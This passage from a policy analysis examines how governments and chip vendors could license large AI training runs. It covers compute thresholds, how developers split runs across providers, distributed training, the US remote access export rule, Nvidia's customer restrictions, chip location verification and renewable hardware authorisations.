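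Heim and colleagues would close this route by extending the legal duties to in-house computing. Egan and Heim acknowledge that the 2021 order probably isn't enough for this and that the President might have to issue a new one. Without those duties, an approval body would have to persuade chip sellers.

Developers could also rent computing power abroad. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them belonging to American technology companies. Many of these would be too small for a large training run. An H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about 7,000 and would need more than a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. But an American approval body would have little influence over a large foreign provider, and Heim and colleagues expected strict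 rules in one country to drive some customers to other countries.

### Several providers and distant sites

Bank customers who want to avoid a report on a $10,000 cash transaction sometimes split it into smaller ones. A developer could split a training run in the same way, by training for 50 days with one provider and then moving its checkpoint to another. Each provider would count only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold.

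Heim and colleagues reply that providers should measure the rate of computing as well as the total. In this example each provider rents out 29,000 H100s, which is enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if the customer stays with that provider. A rule based on cluster size would therefore require approval from the start.

Egan and Heim argue that splitting a run between providers becomes impractical if the threshold is just above the size of existing models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold with each. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be true of a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but two providers could share a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶. Egan and Heim expect few customers to fall so close to the threshold, but a developer that wanted to avoid approval could choose a run of that size.

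Splitting a training run across several providers used to be technically difficult. During training, the chips must combine their adjustments to the model, normally after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, that means exchanging about 800 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link between two cities would take 64 seconds to send that much data. If a training step takes ten seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

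Newer methods let each site train alone for longer before combining results. If the sites exchanged adjustments every 500 steps, the same 64-second delay would follow every 5,000 seconds of work, adding just over 1% to the training time. In January 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported training models with billions of parameters in roughly this way, with similar quality and about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The start-up Prime Intellect had already trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents.

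That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. It showed that training over the internet is possible, but it didn't show that a developer could build a leading model that way without losing quality or time. Distributing a run also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. If ten providers each supplied 2,900 H100s, each would have a customer paying about $14 million for 100 days of use, which would be hard to overlook.

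Connecting the ten customers is difficult. Providers could exchange data about large accounts, within the limits of antitrust law, and Egan and Heim mention methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. It would probably be simpler for each provider to report large accounts to the approval body, which could add them up. Shell companies would still be a problem, so checks on who owns each customer would matter more as distributed training improved.

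### When less computing is enough

As developers learn to train more efficiently, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP will gradually miss more capable models. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model that had needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need an eighth as much, or about 3,600 H100s for 100 days. The uncertainty range for the halving time was five to 14 months, which would put the number of H100s between about 1,000 and 8,800.

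Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Lowering it keeps the same capabilities covered but brings in more and more customers, many with harmless projects. Each provider then has more checks to make, and more providers are big enough to serve an applicant that the others refuse. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer needs only 2,900 H100s, and a regime that depends on a few large intermediaries starts to lose control over who gets the compute.

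Supporters can reply that the leading developers benefit from better methods too. They tend to use the computing power they save to train still more capable models, so the largest runs should continue to produce the newest abilities. This is a good argument for using a threshold to identify the most advanced models, but a much weaker one for using it to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, because smaller developers can reach the same level a few years later without crossing the threshold.

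### Improvement after the main run

Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training run. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Another is to let the finished model do more computing before it answers.

One example is R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025 and had trained to reason through problems at length. By DeepSeek's account, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek later said that the reasoning training cost $294,000, about 5% of the cost it had reported for the underlying model's main training run. That main run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so neither stage came near 10²⁵ FLOP. The cost figures leave out earlier experiments and staff, and DeepSeek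 had an interest in appearing efficient, but even several times $294,000 would have been a small sum.

An approval body could respond by counting all the training a model has received. The developer would need a new approval when later work took the total over the threshold. This would catch developers that did a lot of reinforcement learning, but it would not have caught R1. It would also depend on developers declaring their training honestly, because a provider can't tell from a bill whether a customer is starting a new model or improving an old one.

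Heim and colleagues would also have providers monitor how customers use finished models. A provider could notice when a model is serving millions of people or working on hard problems for a long time, because both take a lot of computing. Egan and Heim limited their scheme to training. Including use would cover more of the risk, but it would also affect many ordinary businesses that run large AI services and have never trained a model.

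Open-weight models are the hardest case for either version. A customer that downloads one starts with the results of a training run somebody else has already paid for. If the customer then spends $300,000 on further training, a large provider would see a fairly small account and have no obvious reason to ask about it.

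## Could chip vendors enforce a licence for training runs?

A developer that trains in its own data centres can ignore a cloud provider's refusal, but it still needs AI chips, and few companies supply them. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided about 60% of the world's AI computing power. Chips designed by Google and Amazon provided most of the rest.

Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all design accelerators and pay other companies to make them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory, and SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025.

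Nvidia can't stop Google from training on its own TPUs, whereas TSMC could in principle refuse to make chips for either company. But TSMC knows much less than Nvidia about where the chips end up, and refusing would mean turning away some of its largest customers.

In-house chips are also becoming an alternative to Nvidia's for other developers. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. If Nvidia alone refused to supply a developer, the developer would lose time and money adapting its software but could probably still train a large model. An approval body would need Google and Amazon to refuse as well.

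Chinese chips are a weaker substitute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Huawei is expected to make 1.6 million chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million together, and Cambricon 300,000. China's total supply, including chips made abroad, would reach at most 3.5 million, against demand for well over 5 million. Many of these chips are also slower than Nvidia's best. An American developer would struggle to switch to them, because BIS, the export control bureau, warned in 2025 that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere could break US export rules.

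### The remote access rule of November 2026

The law already makes chip suppliers find out who will use their chips, though only to keep computing power from certain foreign companies. The remote access rule of November 2026 imposes this duty in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The licence requirement starts when such companies have access to more than 12 million TPP at a foreign data centre.

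TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates how many chips of each type it takes to exceed the threshold.

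| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Chips totalling 12 million TPP can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in Biden's order. In a little over four months, they could perform as much computation as the main training run behind DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese company just below the threshold could therefore still train an important model, though not one of the largest.

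Suppose that a server maker has an order for 4,000 H100s from a data centre in Norway. Under the rule, the sale would go roughly as follows:

1. The server maker asks for the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer.
2. It adds up the computing that covered companies can use there and at any *linked* data centres, which share work over a network. A company renting 400 H100s in Norway and another 400 at a linked site would be over the threshold.
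3. If the total is too high, the server maker applies for a licence, and BIS decides case by case. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a violation unless it can resolve the doubt.
4. If the total is low enough, the server maker can ship without a licence under this section. But it must tell the data centre that using the chips above the threshold for covered companies would require one, as Jones Day explains.
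5. If the data centre later takes on enough Chinese business to cross the threshold, it needs its own licence, even though the chips haven't moved.

The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips for any use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports the sales every month. Foreign data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The new section does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

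The same rule formally ended the more ambitious *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have divided the world into tiers and required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. It also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to repeal it. In the meantime, companies were unsure which older controls survived. Holland & Knight (2026) found that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, added to the confusion. In 2026, BIS guidance confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies still needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements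 extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

### Authority over remote computing

BIS had told companies for years that renting out computing was outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned that a company selling computing power sends its customer no goods, software or technology. (The directive against Fable 5 ran into the same difficulty.)

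The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud services. The bill has passed the House but not the Senate, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute. That is awkward for the government but not decisive, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has. In its text, BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

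The duties on suppliers are easier to defend than those on data centres. Export law has long made licences depend on what a buyer intends to do with the goods, so BIS can plausibly ask a server maker about its customer's customers. But a foreign data centre that starts serving a Chinese company sends nothing across a border and may not hand anything over. The rule therefore classifies the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law covers. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt existing data centres from.

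BIS also claims that its October 2023 restriction on chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China always covered data centres that provided more than half their computing to such a company. It says companies in breach should report themselves. National Law Review mocks this reading, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres contestable. Even if the claim is doubtful, it gives officials leverage, because a cloud company that may have broken the law for three years has a strong reason to cooperate.

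Courts may not settle any of this soon, because the 2018 export control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A company could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers. The administration also seems to have been divided over whether to issue the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release, and WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as evidence of disagreement.

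### Nvidia's conditions for its customers

Nvidia began restricting its customers before the November rule. In the summer of 2026 it reportedly told cloud companies worldwide that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China to get new contracts. Sales staff passed this on verbally, and it doesn't seem to appear in any official document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Existing contracts were unaffected. Nvidia also more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips that year (TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

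This was close to a voluntary approval regime, with Nvidia setting the condition and withholding chips from companies that didn't meet it. A cloud company with mostly Chinese customers could keep those customers only by giving up new hardware. But the limit nearly matches the line BIS later drew when it interpreted the 2023 rule, so Nvidia may have been anticipating the law rather than going beyond it.

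Companies that sell Nvidia's chips reacted more strongly once the rule came out. Singh, citing CNBC, reports that they told *neoclouds*, smaller companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to drop all their Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. The rule allows some business with Chinese customers, so this is the excessive caution that Kraakman's analysis predicts.

Nvidia also told partners such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Cloud companies there complained that nobody had explained how to apply for a licence, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. Some banks stopped providing about $500 million of credit for the Singapore company Aolani's planned project to supply ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

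On 30 November Nvidia announced further measures. Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the identity and location of chips. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, but Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia will also apply the November rule worldwide and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

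### How voluntary were these measures?

Congress very probably influenced the timing of the November measures. Nvidia announced them the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from House committees in private (The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*). He had returned only the week before, after resigning amid reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling chips. After the private sessions, Representative Brian Mast suggested that Nvidia's controls had been those of a video game chip company (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

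At a public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, though it had stopped selling to Megaspeed after it could not inspect some shipments (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

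The hearings don't explain the 51% condition as well, because it came months before them. But Nvidia was already under political pressure. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said members of both parties had been raising concerns for several months (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia also needs the government's permission to sell its better chips in China. It therefore had the two motives that often make intermediaries cooperate: fear of legislation and dependence on official favours.

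Nvidia's attitude to legislation was mixed. In late November, CNBC reported that Nvidia had warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose cloud companies to legal action. Days later, Nvidia said it supported giving the new remote access rules a basis in statute. These positions can be consistent, since Congress could confirm the November rule without going as far as the bill. Nvidia clearly preferred a narrower law.

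The episode is the best evidence so far that a chip vendor will turn away customers under political pressure, but it may not predict how Nvidia would treat American developers. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply, so refusing an order cost little as long as someone else wanted the same chips, and sellers were soon looking for other buyers. If supply exceeded demand, each refusal would lose a sale. The companies that lost out were also Chinese, or depended on Chinese customers, and had little political support in Washington. Leading American developers could complain to Congress, and Nvidia has invested in several of them.

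### Finding diverted chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate predates the 2026 restrictions, and its range is too wide to show whether they have reduced smuggling.

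A rack of B300 chips that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China in October 2026. That price, almost five times the usual one, suggests the controls had made the chips scarce there. It also creates an incentive to evade the controls, because anyone who gets a rack into China can gain up to about $2.2 million before other costs.

Legal rental may have mattered as much as smuggling. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, arranged to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in South-East Asia, which is not far below the middle estimate for the number of chips smuggled in a year. A location check would not have flagged the rental, because the chips would have been where they were supposed to be.

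*Location verification* can use the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. The signature shows that a particular chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy.

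Parts of this technology are already on sale. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026. It uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to send readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On the two newer generations, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will check locations during audits. That makes it hard to judge how well the system would work against a deceptive customer.

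One objection is security. Any program that reports on a data centre gives attackers another way in, and a list of where the world's accelerators are would interest spies. Publishing the program's code lets customers see what it collects, and a check that only reads data can't shut a chip down. But customers still have to trust the service that receives the data.

This may not reassure foreign governments. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Supporters of location checks reply that verified buyers could get faster export approval, which would give honest data centre operators a reason to accept the checks. That incentive should appeal to a cloud company in Malaysia but probably not to the Chinese government.

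Cost is the weakest objection, because the chips already contain much of the necessary hardware and the messages are very small. Most of the expense would come from following up failed checks, since a chip that stops responding may be stolen, broken or just switched off.

As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a working method of location verification before export, and would require suppliers to report diverted chips to BIS. The bill has bipartisan support but had not become law by early December 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing that Huang had successfully lobbied against chip restrictions in the previous year's defence bill and that lawmakers were trying again. They have little time, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

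### Chips that need permission to keep running

A stronger proposal would make the chip depend on a renewable authorisation. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, described a version called *offline licensing* in 2024. The chip would contain a protected counter and run at full speed only until it had used up an allowance. It would then slow down or stop until its owner installed a new authorisation with a valid digital signature. The owner could deliver the authorisation as a small file, so the chip would not need a permanent internet connection.

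Suppose each authorisation allows an H100-class chip 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a week's work at 40% utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 29,000 such chips takes 100 days, so each chip needs 15 authorisations, and the whole run needs 435,000. If the issuer withdrew its approval, it would stop signing new authorisations, and training at full speed would end within a week. A chip vendor would then have roughly the power a cloud provider has, even though the developer owned the hardware.

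The individual techniques for enforcing a licence on a chip are familiar. Phones check digital signatures before they run new software, and Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Combining these techniques into a system that resists a determined owner is much harder. The owner has physical access to the chip for years and can afford specialist equipment, and a method that defeated one chip might work on every chip of the same design. Nobody has deployed such a system on large numbers of AI accelerators. New chips also take years to design, so a decision made now would affect only later generations.

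Reliability would worry developers most. If one renewal in a thousand failed, about 29 of the 29,000 chips would stop each week. The chips in a large training job run in step, so a few stopped chips can hold up all the others. Issuing authorisations several weeks ahead would give engineers time to fix mistakes, but it would let an unapproved run continue for longer.

The signing key is an even larger risk. Anyone who stole it could authorise any chip, and a hostile or careless issuer could slow down data centres around the world, including those that serve hospitals and banks. Nvidia argued in 2025 that its chips should contain no kill switches, partly for this reason. Designers could make the chips slow down rather than stop, or require several independent organisations to sign each authorisation, which would make theft and abuse harder but create more ways for a legitimate renewal to fail.

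Foreign buyers would have to accept that an issuer in the United States could disable equipment they had paid for. Many would look for other chips, and Huawei would gain a good sales argument. The American government has already used export law to force a model, Fable 5, off the market, so assurances that officials would use this power sparingly might not persuade many people. An international issuer would be easier to trust, but nobody has set one up.

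### Approving the run as well as the buyer

Controls on who gets chips do little to regulate training runs themselves. The November rule restricts companies based on where they are headquartered and how much computing they can use. An American developer can train a model of any size, at home or abroad, without seeking BIS approval for the model. A small Chinese company must stay below the computing threshold or use a licensed data centre, even if its project is harmless.

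Some provisions depend on what the chips are used for. A data centre can exceed the threshold without a licence if the computing is used only to recommend products or content and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company. BIS has therefore already asked suppliers and data centres to distinguish between kinds of AI work, but has given them little help.

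Export licences can also set conditions on what the buyer does after the sale. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the recipient to have customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. BIS might add a similar condition about large training runs to licences for foreign data centres. Nvidia needs no comparable licence to sell chips to a data centre in Texas, so for domestic sales an approval body would have to rely on Nvidia's own terms of sale.

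Nvidia could enforce a licence by the same method as its 51% condition. It would announce that it will supply new chips only to companies that get approval for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and require their large customers to do the same. When a data centre operator ordered more chips, Nvidia would ask for a list of these runs and their approvals. It could send auditors to check the list against electricity bills and customer accounts. A company that had hidden an unapproved run would lose its place in the queue for the next generation of chips.

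This would reach Meta and xAI as well as developers that rent computing power. But Nvidia can see much less of a training run than a cloud provider can. It would normally learn about an unapproved run when the customer next placed an order, and the model might be finished by then. An auditor could easily miss a run if the company had thousands of other jobs to show.

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days needs about 0.2% of that. Nvidia can't take back the chips it has sold, and owners can decline a software update that would restrict them. A new condition of sale would therefore influence how owners use their existing chips only if they want to buy more.

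Frontier developers have a strong wish to keep buying the newest chips. A B300 has about 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so a developer that could not buy B300s would need about 3.4 H100s in place of each one, along with more buildings and electricity. The disadvantage would grow with each generation. A developer that wanted only one dangerous model, or was content to stay a generation behind, would have much less to lose.

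Renewable authorisations would let the approval body act during a run, but only on chips built to need them. A chip can count its operations, but those operations look much the same whether the model is learning to design medicines or weapons. The approval body would therefore still have to examine the developer's plans, precautions and test results before deciding whether to let the issuer sign the authorisation.

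Google would be the natural issuer of licences for its TPUs, but it would then be authorising its own runs, so an outside body would have to hold at least one of the signing keys. Google would have to accept that voluntarily, unless TSMC refused to make chips without the mechanism. American export rules already require TSMC and other chipmakers to examine some of their customers, because the rules presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless the designer or the chip qualifies for an exception. Chipmakers could similarly check that a design included the mechanism, but they would learn nothing about the models that customers later trained on the chips.
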